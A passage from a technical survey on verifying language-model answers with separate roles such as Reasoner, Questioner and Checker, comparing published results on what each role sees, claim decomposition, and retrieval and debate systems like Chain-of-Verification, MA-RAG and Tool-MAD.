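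One fix is to keep every draft, passage and decision in a permanent log and produce the cleaned text from it. The recovery result applies to the log because nothing is removed. The cleaned text may carry less information about *E*, which is acceptable because its purpose is to contain only supported claims. The growing collection in Shin's appendix could serve as the log, but the implementation has no separate step that produces a cleaned text.

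### Information is not correctness

An agent could also preserve all the information in its evidence and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the agent in the one-bit example reports 0 whenever it reads 1, and 1 whenever it reads 0. Its output still carries 0.531 bits, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it, but the reported value is wrong 90% of the time. Similarly, a system could paste all its passages under a conclusion that none of them supports, and its output would still carry the maximum possible information, *H*(*E*).

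This weakens the link between the theory and grounding, which depends on whether passages entail the claims. Shin acknowledges that the grounding score in the experiments does not estimate *I*(*E*; *O*) but argues that the two tend to move in the same direction. There is some reason to expect this, because an agent that has lost the trial's figures cannot write claims that the figures entail, except by luck or from memory. Losing information therefore limits what an agent can ground, though keeping it doesn't ensure grounding.

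Tran and Kiela avoid the gap between evidence and correctness by applying the inequality to the correct answer *Y* instead of *E*. Let *C* be everything in a single model's input, and let *M* be the messages that a group of agents derives from *C*. Then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), and the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*, because anyone with *C* could write the same messages and apply the same decision rule to them.

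This version of the argument counts against EGSR as well as debate. A single model that had all the evidence and used it perfectly could imitate the Reasoner, the Questioner and the Checker without losing any information in messages between them. The case for separate roles therefore depends on real models using evidence imperfectly. Tran and Kiela predict that groups of models will become competitive as a single model's use of its input gets worse. They also compared a single model with debate on multi-step questions, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, a single model with 500 tokens was right 39.0% of the time and debate 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models produced hardly any useful reasoning at that limit.

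Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that groups can also avoid the constraint when the task needs separate contexts or external tools. For example, a Checker that searches a collection the Reasoner has never seen brings in material that was not in *C*, so the messages are no longer a function of *C* alone.

### What further thinking can add

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to show why this is a problem. If the encryption key is public, an encrypted text carries as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited time could recover the original from it. For any real reader, the encrypted text is nearly useless until somebody decrypts it.

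Their alternative restricts the reader to a set *V* of prediction methods, for instance those a particular kind of model can carry out. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average penalty that any method in *V* can achieve when it predicts *Y* from *X*, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without *X*:

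*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible method, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing *X* can increase the measured information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but the inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that standard measures miss what an observer with limited computing power can learn from transformed data.

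Debate can correct faulty reasoning without adding evidence, which is probably the strongest argument for it. The stroke rates of 40 and 60 per 1,000 already determine that the reduction was one third, so an agent that works this out adds no information about the trial. But the calculation helps a reader or another agent who had accepted that the reduction was "about half". Debate could also help with the gems problem, where the agents had all the facts and only the reasoning was wrong.

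The bound still matters for missing facts, because usable information can grow only from what the messages preserve. If the agents have lost the participants' ages, they can't deduce them from the stroke rates and have to go back to the source. The theory shows only that a helpful transformation may exist, not that debating agents will find it. They may just as well persuade each other to adopt a worse one.

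## What each role is allowed to see

Rereading the source helps less if the Checker has already read the Reasoner's answer. In the stroke example, a Checker that starts from "the drug cut the risk by about half" may look at the rates of 40 and 60, find them close enough and approve the sentence. To guard against this, EGSR's implementation hides the claim and the draft from the Checker.

Suppose the Reasoner and the Checker each misread a yes-or-no fact 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the Checker catches 90% of the Reasoner's mistakes, and both are wrong about only 1% of facts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the Checker catches just 45% of those mistakes, even though it is as accurate as before, and both are wrong about 5.5% of facts. Developers can try to lower the correlation by hiding the Reasoner's text from the Checker or by running the Checker on a different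 model, neither of which happens just by naming a model instance "Checker".

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model can't see its own draft during the check. One model performs all four steps of their method:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
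3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When the model answers a separate question about each person's birthplace, it gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg. The revised list starts with Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead. The method can work because a model often gets a fact wrong in a longer answer but right when asked about it separately. On list questions like this one, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

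The variants differ mainly in how the model carries out the third step:

- **Joint:** a single prompt produces both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** a second prompt contains the questions but not the draft.
- **Factored:** each question has its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either.
- **Factor+revise:** after factored answering, an extra prompt for each question compares the answer with the draft.

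Dhuliawala and colleagues ran these variants on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta:

| Variant | Wikidata lists (precision) | Wikipedia category lists (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
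| Factor+revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Precision is the share of listed names that are correct. F1 combines precision with the share of correct answers that the model found. The biography score comes from an automatic fact-checker.

Hiding the draft improved results on all four tasks, although the gain was small on the short questions. On biographies, it added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. The comparison prompt has to include the draft, but by then the model has already written its answer without seeing the draft.

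As in EGSR, hiding the draft works best with neutral questions. On the Wikipedia category lists, factored answering, which hides the draft, reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions, which contain the claim. In the joint variant, where the model could see the draft, precision was 0.15 with both kinds of question.

On the Wikidata lists, the two-step variant reduced wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

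All the verification answers come from the model's memory. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace, a fresh prompt may well produce the same error. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared biographies generated with Chain-of-Verification to those from PerplexityAI, which searches for sources. Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall, 71.4 to 61.6, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts. They left combining the two approaches to later work.

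*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes such a combination for engineering documents. The system answers each verification question from retrieved documents, searches again when its confidence is low, and flags claims it can't verify. Joseph reports a 28% improvement in factual accuracy, but the main comparison is not usable evidence of what retrieval adds. All nine of its values also appear in the 2023 Chain-of-Verification tables, where they belong to other methods and tasks. For example, Joseph gives scores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for retrieval and 71.4 for the combination. In the 2023 paper, these are the biography scores for no verification, the joint variant and factor+revise, none of which used retrieval.

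### Objections without solutions

*FOR-Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and Dai, 2025) restricts what the Questioner may write as well as what it sees. The Questioner may ask about gaps, hidden assumptions or counterexamples, but it may not propose a solution. (The paper calls this role the Debater, which is Shin's name for the Reasoner.) In the stroke example, the Questioner could ask how the draft gets from 40 and 60 to "about half", but it couldn't write "one third".

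In each round, the Questioner receives the latest answer. The Reasoner receives the original question and all the objections so far, and answers again. An optional Host then writes a final answer from the whole exchange. No role has a source to consult. Only the Reasoner writes corrections, so the Questioner can't replace a right answer with a wrong one of its own, but it also can't supply a missing fact even when it has it.

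GPT-4o answered 92% of school mathematics problems correctly with a single prompt, and 94% with either FOR-Prompting or an ordinary instruction to reason step by step. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B went from 7% to 23% with either method, though adding the Host to FOR-Prompting lowered that method's score to 19%.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the models between roles. GPT-4o reached 93% when Llama asked the questions and 92% with no Questioner. Llama reached 21% when GPT-4o asked the questions, no better than with its own questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small model can be an effective Questioner, but it seems at least as likely that the Questioner made little difference on these problems.

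### Accept, challenge or reject

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives questioning and checking to one role, the verifier. A prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five atomic claims and a short explanation. The verifier sees all of this but not the prover's private reasoning. It can accept the argument, reject it or challenge the most doubtful claim. After a challenge, the prover has to defend the claim or change its answer. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. It can abstain on the rest or send them to a stronger model.

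The main test used 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The system marked 77% of its answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the others. A simpler method, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system reported an answer only when all eight agreed, had higher precision. It reported answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those were right, but it took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the prover and verifier.

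The verifier did catch some errors that repeated sampling missed. Sonnet's eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the prover-verifier system withheld its answer on 8 of them. It also withheld its answer on 27 of the 130 questions where the samples agreed on the right one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that examining an argument gives different information from asking for the answer again.

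Sedoc and colleagues also had Sonnet play both roles within a single response. At first it accepted every argument. When they required at least one challenge, it marked 63% of answers as reliable, and 83.9% of those were right. Precision was almost the same as with two models, but the two-model system reported more answers. Because the comparison changes both the verifier's model and its access to the prover's text, we can't tell which change helped.

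A verifier that reads the argument can also accept a wrong answer because the argument is convincing. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong models' mistakes are harder to detect because an early error often leads to a consistent, well-structured solution, while weaker models tend to contradict themselves. The verifier's knowledge also affects how reliable its judgments are. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, only 15.2% of the answers that Sonnet and Haiku marked as reliable were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the figures were 59.0% and 31.0%.

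### Auditing each draft

*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the check among four roles and repeats it for each new draft. A Skeptic questions the draft's facts, logic and causal claims. A Responder defends the draft, while a Researcher checks the claims and compares its findings with the defence. A Judge receives the plan, the draft and the Researcher's report, then accepts the draft, sends it back for revision or asks for a new plan.

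The Researcher checks claims against the model's memory instead of looking them up, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Its "evidence report" is therefore more text from the same model.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role, MAVEN raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points on both OpenBookQA (school science) and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps). On HaluEval, which tests for false statements, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 98.3%, but a router sent 96.3% of those questions through a shortcut that skips the full audit.

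The quality ratings rose more. On OpenBookQA, the rating for factual accuracy and context went from 83.0 to 93.8 out of 100. However, another model, GPT-4o, judged how good the explanations were, and its ratings don't measure whether a source supports them.

Repeating the audit helped within MAVEN. Limiting the system to a single iteration reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 93.3% on OpenBookQA and from 82.0% to 76.7% on StrategyQA. Both lower figures are below DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy without MAVEN, so much of the audit's benefit there came from fixing errors introduced by the earlier planning and drafting steps. Yao and colleagues did not test a version in which one role did all the checking with the same number of revisions, so repeated revision might give the same benefit without separate roles.

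### When only some roles can read the source

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on access to sources. They ran 7,300 tasks with groups of three, five or seven agents and analysed 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. Two of their datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, contain questions that require facts from several documents.

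In one set-up, no agent had the documents, and in another they all did. A third gave the agents different roles and different access. An evidence reader could use the documents, while a skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer worked from the debate. These are the average accuracies across four teams:

| Who can read the documents | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 35.5% | 15.3% |
| Only some roles | 72.3% | 40.5% |
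| All agents | 76.3% | 51.0% |

Giving all agents the documents cut the failure rate across HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%. Restricted access achieved about 90% of that improvement on HotpotQA and 71% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue questions can involve more steps, so the other agents probably depended more on which details the evidence reader reported.

Role labels had much less effect when access stayed the same. On ethical judgments, where no agent had documents, average accuracy was 61.5% both with and without roles. On financial questions, where the agents had tools in both set-ups, it was 48.7% without roles and 46.7% with them. Pitre and colleagues' matched analysis also found no detectable effect of roles on overall failures. Some of their roles, such as "Deontologist" and "Consequentialist", differ greatly from a Questioner or a Checker, but the results are a reason to doubt that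 labels alone have much effect.

Access to a source doesn't always help. On medical exam questions, teams with roles and textbook retrieval averaged 64%, the same as matching teams that saw only the questions.

The failed debates suggest another reason to let a Checker answer before it reads the discussion. Pitre and colleagues found reasoning errors in 35% of failed debates and 35% of successful ones, but agents kept a wrong framing after being corrected in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

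Restricting the source creates problems of its own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents with private documents, including treating a colleague's report of the evidence as the evidence itself. The verifier in Pitre and colleagues' role set-up was exposed to this, because it judged whether an answer fitted the question and the debate. If the evidence reader misread a passage, the verifier could not compare its report with the original. A Checker should therefore see the source even when it can't see the draft, which is how EGSR's implementation works:

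| Design | Reasoner sees | Questioner sees | Checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGSR, implementation | Claim and evidence | Reasoning and evidence | Question and five passages |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | User's question | User's question and draft | One verification question |
| FOR-Prompting | Question and objections | Latest answer | No separate Checker |
| Prover-verifier deliberation | Question and challenges | Question, answer, claims and explanation | Same as Questioner |
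| MAVEN | Question, plan and feedback | Draft | Skeptic's questions and Responder's defence |
| Pitre and colleagues, role set-up | Question and documents (evidence reader) | Question and debate (skeptic) | Question and debate (verifier) |

### Copies and different models

Two instances of one model have the same parameters, so they may share gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning even when they read different text. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often this leads to identical mistakes when models translate programming tasks into formal logic. When two attempts in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. Using a different formal language for each attempt reduced these figures to 21.9% and 5.7%.

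Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested restricted access while keeping the model the same. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session that saw only the finished text had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the session that produced the text, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than the fresh session. Song first reported that the fresh session also clearly beat a single review in the original session, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

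Tsui's study, cited by Song, gives another reason to hide where a text came from. In it, 14 open models without reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in outside text. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

Using a different model for the Checker seems more promising. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured a Checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers the Checker accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of the accepted ones are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and tended to be largest when the Checker came from a different model family. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

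A model's high acceptance of its own errors does not by itself show that the errors are linked, because a lenient Checker would accept many wrong answers from any model (*Verification Mirage*, 2026). But leniency alone doesn't explain Lu and colleagues' finding that models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The gain from self-checking may have been weak partly because Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of their solutions, which left less for a second check to find.

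Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave different reviewers identical solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the solutions and could revise each one once after a rejection:

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – |
| Same model | 58% | 85% | 35% |
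| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 4% | 0% |

The same-model reviewer rejected more of the model's wrong answers than any other reviewer did, but it also rejected many right ones. The improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the difference between its final accuracy and self-review's was not. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. This affected 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and may make it look less likely to reject right answers than it was.

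Self-review did little damage mainly because Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers that the same-model reviewer rejected. It changed the other 3 to wrong answers. Tanveer calculates that if Gemini had followed all 18 rejections, its accuracy would have fallen below the 52% it achieved with no reviewer.

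## Asking questions and finding evidence to answer them

Access to a source helps only if the system looks up the right thing. In the stroke example, it had to ask about age as well as the size of the reduction. The Questioner therefore has to pick out the statements that matter and turn them into questions, which become searches.

### From a sentence to a search

Consider an invented claim: "After Riverton made its buses free in 2014, bus journeys rose by 40% because people gave up driving." It contains three atomic claims:

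1. Riverton made its buses free in 2014.
2. Bus journeys in Riverton then rose by 40%.
3. The rise happened because people gave up driving.

The third claim comes from the word "because".

For the second claim, the Questioner could ask how many bus journeys people made in Riverton in 2013 and in 2015. For the third, it could ask how people made these journeys before the buses were free. The system then shortens each question to a search query, such as "Riverton annual bus journeys 2013 2015". The query should leave out "40%", because pages that contain this figure may simply repeat the claim.

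Suppose the search finds the transport authority's annual figures and a passenger survey. Journeys rose from 2.0 million to 2.8 million, an increase of 40%. But in the survey, 60% of the new journeys replaced walking and only 15% replaced driving. The explanation would then be wrong even if the first two claims were right.

A useful question targets a claim that the verdict depends on, and it does not presuppose the answer. A source has to be able to answer it, and a different answer would change the conclusion. Each of these weak questions fails one of the four tests:

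| Weak question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| How many buses does Riverton own? | The verdict does not depend on it | When did Riverton stop charging fares? |
| Why did free buses persuade so many people to stop driving? | It assumes that they did | How did people make these journeys before 2014? |
| Were free buses a good idea? | No source can settle it | How many bus journeys did people make in 2013 and 2015? |
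| Did bus journeys increase? | "Yes" fits a rise of 5% as well as 40% | By what percentage did bus journeys change? |

The last weak question is the easiest to overlook, because it is about the right claim and a source can answer it. EGSR's six question types don't prevent any of these problems. For example, a demand for evidence can be about a detail that makes no difference.

Each question should also cover only one point, since a source may contain the answer to only half of a double question. One task at TREC 2025, an evaluation organised by the US standards agency NIST, enforced this rule. Systems had to write ten ranked questions that would help a reader judge whether to trust a news article, and software removed any compound questions before scoring. *A LangChain-Based Framework for Investigative Question Generation Using Large Language Models* (Faisal and Chowdhury) describes ten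 attempts with different models and settings, which scored between 0.081 and 0.215. The score measures similarity to questions that human assessors had written, so a good question that no assessor thought of may get no credit. The system also read only the first 2,000 characters of each article, so it could not ask about anything after that point.

### RARR and AVeriTeC

The sequence of asking, searching and correcting is older than the current systems with several roles. In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced RARR, which repairs text that a language model has already written. A model writes questions about the statements in the text, and a search engine finds web pages for each question. The model then checks whether the text and the page imply the same answer. If they don't, it edits the text to agree with the page and tries to change as little else as possible.

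Given the Riverton sentence and the survey, RARR should change "because people gave up driving" and leave the 40% unchanged. Its main weakness is that it tends to keep statements when its search finds no source for them, so a reader can't assume that every sentence in the edited text is supported by evidence.

AVeriTeC (2023), a dataset by Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhijiang Guo and Andreas Vlachos, records the evidence for each of its 4,568 claims as questions and answers. One annotator wrote the questions and answers and gave a verdict, then a different annotator chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the verdicts differed, the claim went back for more questions. This procedure tests whether the recorded evidence is enough without anything else the first annotator knew.

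### When splitting a claim helps

Splitting a claim can expose an error that its correct parts would otherwise hide. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from SciFact about APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. In both versions of the claim, APOE4 increases two markers of the disease in lab-grown neurons. In one version this causes certain neurons to degenerate, and in the other it delays their degeneration. A checking model accepted both versions when it judged them whole. When it judged three parts of each separately, it accepted every part of one version and rejected the last part of the other.

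Only some claims can benefit in this way. In the same test, about 23 of the 188 claims (12%) used a conjunction to join two or more assertions. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a system trained to split claims. The system sometimes left a statement with several parts whole and then accepted all of it on partial evidence.

Earlier studies disagree about whether splitting improves verdicts overall. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that much depends on which evidence accompanies each part. They took 399 complex rumours that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The open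 model Qwen3-14B then judged the original rumours in three set-ups:

- the whole rumour with all its articles;
- the separate parts, with all the articles repeated after each one;
- the separate parts, each with only the sentences marked for it.

Splitting significantly improved results only with the marked sentences. Repeating all the articles did not help and often made the verdicts worse, including on two other collections of claims.

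These results show what splitting a claim can achieve under very good conditions. Human annotators had chosen the sentences, and in the main comparison the model also received the correct label for each part. Marking the sentences removes a lot of irrelevant text, so some of the improvement may come from better evidence selection rather than from splitting the claim.

The labels also suggest why a single part can matter so much. About 81 of the rumours were false, but only about 97 of all 1,169 parts were, so most false rumours probably had just one or two false parts among several that were true or unverified.

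Splitting a claim into parts can also introduce errors. Suppose a Checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and the system accepts a claim only if every part passes. A true claim then passes 86% of the time if the Questioner splits it into three parts, but only 60% of the time if it splits the same claim into ten. The finer split rejects many more true claims but catches only slightly more false ones. If one part is false, the system wrongly accepts the claim 4.5% of the time with three parts and 3.2% with ten.

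The type of error also matters. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the human labels with a model's predictions, cautious "unverified" labels did less damage to the final verdict than confident wrong ones. In the Riverton example, a Checker that can't interpret the survey should report that the third claim is not covered, which leaves the overall verdict open. If it guesses instead, the verdict may be wrong.

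When a claim is split, its parts can also lose their context. "Journeys rose by 40%" leaves out the town, the years and the type of journey, so a report about trains in another city could appear to support it. Akhter and colleagues checked by hand that each part made sense without the original rumour. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* scores each part for clarity, faithfulness and whether a source could verify it. It also scores the whole set for coverage and uniqueness, which should penalise a split that drops a causal link or repeats the same claim in different words.

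### One search or several

The simplest systems search once, using the user's question as the query, and reason from the results. This often works when a single passage contains the answer, but it tends to fail when the system has to answer one question before it can write the next.

Nguyen, Chin and Tai (2025), in *MA-RAG*, give the example of a question about the paternal grandfather of Edward de Vere, the 17th Earl of Oxford. A system that searched for "paternal grandfather of Edward De Vere, 17th Earl of Oxford" found passages about Edward and his family, and answered with the name of his father, the 16th Earl. MA-RAG divides the work differently:

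1. A planner breaks the question into two steps: find the father, then find the father's father.
2. A step definer writes a specific question for the current step.
3. A search tool retrieves passages for it.
4. An extractor keeps only the sentences that bear on the question.
5. An answerer writes the answer, which becomes available to the next step.

After the first step returned John de Vere, the 16th Earl, the step definer could ask who John's father was. The search then found the correct answer, the 15th Earl.

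Nguyen and colleagues removed the planner and the extractor in turn. They used Llama 3 70B and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. Natural Questions mostly needs one fact per question, while 2WikiMultihopQA, like HotpotQA, needs several:

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58.1% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| No planner | 57.9% | 36.2% | 26.4% |
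| No extractor | 53.4% | 43.4% | 38.2% |

The planner made almost no difference on simple questions but a very large difference on questions with several steps. The extractor helped with both, which fits the finding by Akhter and colleagues that well-chosen sentences matter. Not every role needs a large model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, using the 8B version of Llama 3 lowered accuracy only to 42.5% when it was the step definer, but to 34.5% when it was the answerer.

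However, MA-RAG has no Checker, and its planner runs only once, before any search. If the first step returned the wrong father, the second would look up the wrong man's parents, and no later step would check the result.

Another approach is to ask after each search whether the system has found enough evidence. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Debate-Augmented RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which decides this by debate. A proponent argues that the current queries and passages are sufficient, a challenger argues for dropping or adding queries, and a judge picks one side. The debate continues until the queries stop changing or three rounds have passed.

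A second debate then settles the answer. The proponent first answers from the passages, and the challenger from the model's memory. In one example, the question was whom Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The proponent misread the passages and answered Nina, while the challenger answered Jackie. In the next round, the proponent pointed to a passage about Fez marrying Laurie, and both changed their answers to Laurie.

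Hu and colleagues tested the two debates separately with Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 questions from each collection:

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no debate | 38.2% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Debate about the search only | 38.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% |
| Debate about the answer only | 34.4% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Both debates | 36.8% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

On multi-step questions, most of the improvement came from debating the answer. The debate about the search changed little, because it ended with an average of only 1.17 queries per question on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The judge evidently sided with the proponent most of the time. MA-RAG's much larger gain from planning suggests that writing the necessary questions at the start works better than debating whether the first one was enough, although the two systems used models of very different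 sizes.

More searching can also lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared a single search with IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning steps and searches. IRCoT raised accuracy from 14.8% to 22.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA but lowered it from 38.2% to 28.6% on Natural Questions. A system that searches repeatedly should therefore be able to recognise simple questions and stop early.

### Searching in different places

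In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two debaters assess a claim and search for evidence again in every round, one in a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other on the live web. Each retrieves three documents, gives a verdict, and reads the other's answer before writing its next query. The debate ends early if the verdicts match and both answers score high enough for grounding and relevance. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds, using the transcript and the scores.

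With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Tool-MAD was right about 71.0% of claims on average across four collections. MADKE, a debate system that searches only once, before the debate starts, was right about 68.0%. Each collection contributed only 200 claims, and Tool-MAD's margin of error on each was about ±6 percentage points, so this difference could easily be chance. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was much larger, with Tool-MAD at 74.0% and MADKE at 56.5%. But Llama without any search or debate reached 58.4%, so something other than the timing of its search probably hurt MADKE's score.

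Jeong and colleagues also compared using new queries with searching for the original claim in every round. New queries improved accuracy only slightly, by 2.5 points (five claims out of 200) on one collection, 2.0 on another and 1.0 on a third, with no change on the fourth.

Using two different sources made a much bigger difference:

| What the two debaters search | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% |
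| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Web and web | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia and web | 71.0% |

Two debaters with the same search tool probably retrieve many of the same documents, so if one misses a piece of evidence, the other is likely to miss it too. Giving them different sources has a similar benefit to using a different model as the Checker.

### When the evidence is enough

A set of passages is sufficient for an atomic claim if it settles whether the claim is true. Some passages, read together, must entail either the claim or its negation. There are four possible results:

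| Do any passages entail the claim? | Do any entail its negation? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supported |
| No | Yes | Refuted |
| No | No | Not covered |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting |

Passages sometimes have to be read together because no single one is enough. For example, identifying Edward de Vere's grandfather takes one passage that names his father and another that names his father's father.

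The system can call a claim with several parts supported only if it finds support for every part, but refuting one part is enough to refute the whole claim. When searches are limited, it therefore makes sense to start with the part most likely to be wrong, which in the Riverton claim is the explanation.

A result of "not covered" does not refute a claim. If the search had found no passenger survey, that would have been no reason to think that the new passengers had not been drivers. Missing evidence refutes a claim only when the source would have to contain that evidence if the claim were true. Mary Engle Pennington's absence from the National Inventors Hall of Fame's complete list for 2019 refutes the claim that she entered that year, but her absence from the results of a web search would not.

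A result of "not covered" may also mean only that the query was poor. When Tool-MAD checked a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott had batted in, the first search returned figures for single seasons, and the verdict was "not enough info". A later query for "total career RBIs" found the total, 1,860, which settled the claim. In another case, a query about the ownership history of the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian* found only part of the answer, but a query about the relationship between two named companies found the full chain of ownership.

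Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. Akhter and colleagues used only articles published within two days of each event, and their annotators labelled 34% of the parts unverified. A system that records "not covered" should therefore also record when and where it searched, so it can search again later.

Language models seem to judge retrieved evidence sufficient too readily. Hu and colleagues tested 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. For 338 of them, the retrieved passages did not contain the correct answer, yet the models' debate about the search rarely added a query. In a few of these cases the passages may have been sufficient, because a passage can support an answer such as "yes" without containing the word, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

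The debate about the answer raised accuracy on these 338 questions from 7.1% to 19.2%. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness to poor retrieval, which is right as far as accuracy goes. But many of the additional correct answers probably came from the model's memory, which the challenger is told to use. A system meant to ground its answers in evidence should mark such an answer as unsourced, even when it is correct.

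A more demanding test would follow AVeriTeC's procedure by giving a fresh model instance the claim, the questions and the answers with their passages, but not the earlier reasoning. If the instance couldn't reach a verdict from these alone, the system would search again. The instance could still fill gaps from memory, so it should also have to name the passages that settle each part of the claim.

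### Sources that disagree

Two sources may seem to conflict because they describe different things. Suppose a newspaper reports that bus journeys in Riverton rose by 25%, while the transport authority's figures show a 40% rise. If the newspaper counted only weekdays, both numbers can be right. The next question should be what each source measured, before the Checker tries to decide which one to believe.

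Dates are a common cause of such conflicts. Tool-MAD's web search found that the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida, had recently died, which contradicted a claim that one of the test collections labelled "supported" based on older information. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also attributes some errors to web evidence from a different time than the claim. Including the date in the atomic claim makes the mismatch visible, because "X was police chief in 2018" and "X is police chief now" need different evidence.

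Other conflicts are real, and a system needs a way to report them. AVeriTeC has a separate verdict for conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. Tool-MAD instead instructs its debaters to answer "not enough info" when the evidence is unclear or inconsistent. A reader then can't tell whether the search found nothing or found contradictory sources.

Tool-MAD's scores can also lead it to settle a conflict for the wrong reason. For a claim about the classification of the plant genus *Stomatochaeta*, the Wikipedia debater repeatedly answered "supported" and the web debater "refuted". The system chose "refuted", partly because the web debater's answers had higher grounding scores. But the system scores each answer against the documents that the same debater retrieved, so a debater can score high by keeping close to its documents even if the other debater's documents are better. On average, right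 answers did have higher scores than wrong ones in all four collections, so the scores are useful, but they can't replace a judgment about the sources.

### False sources

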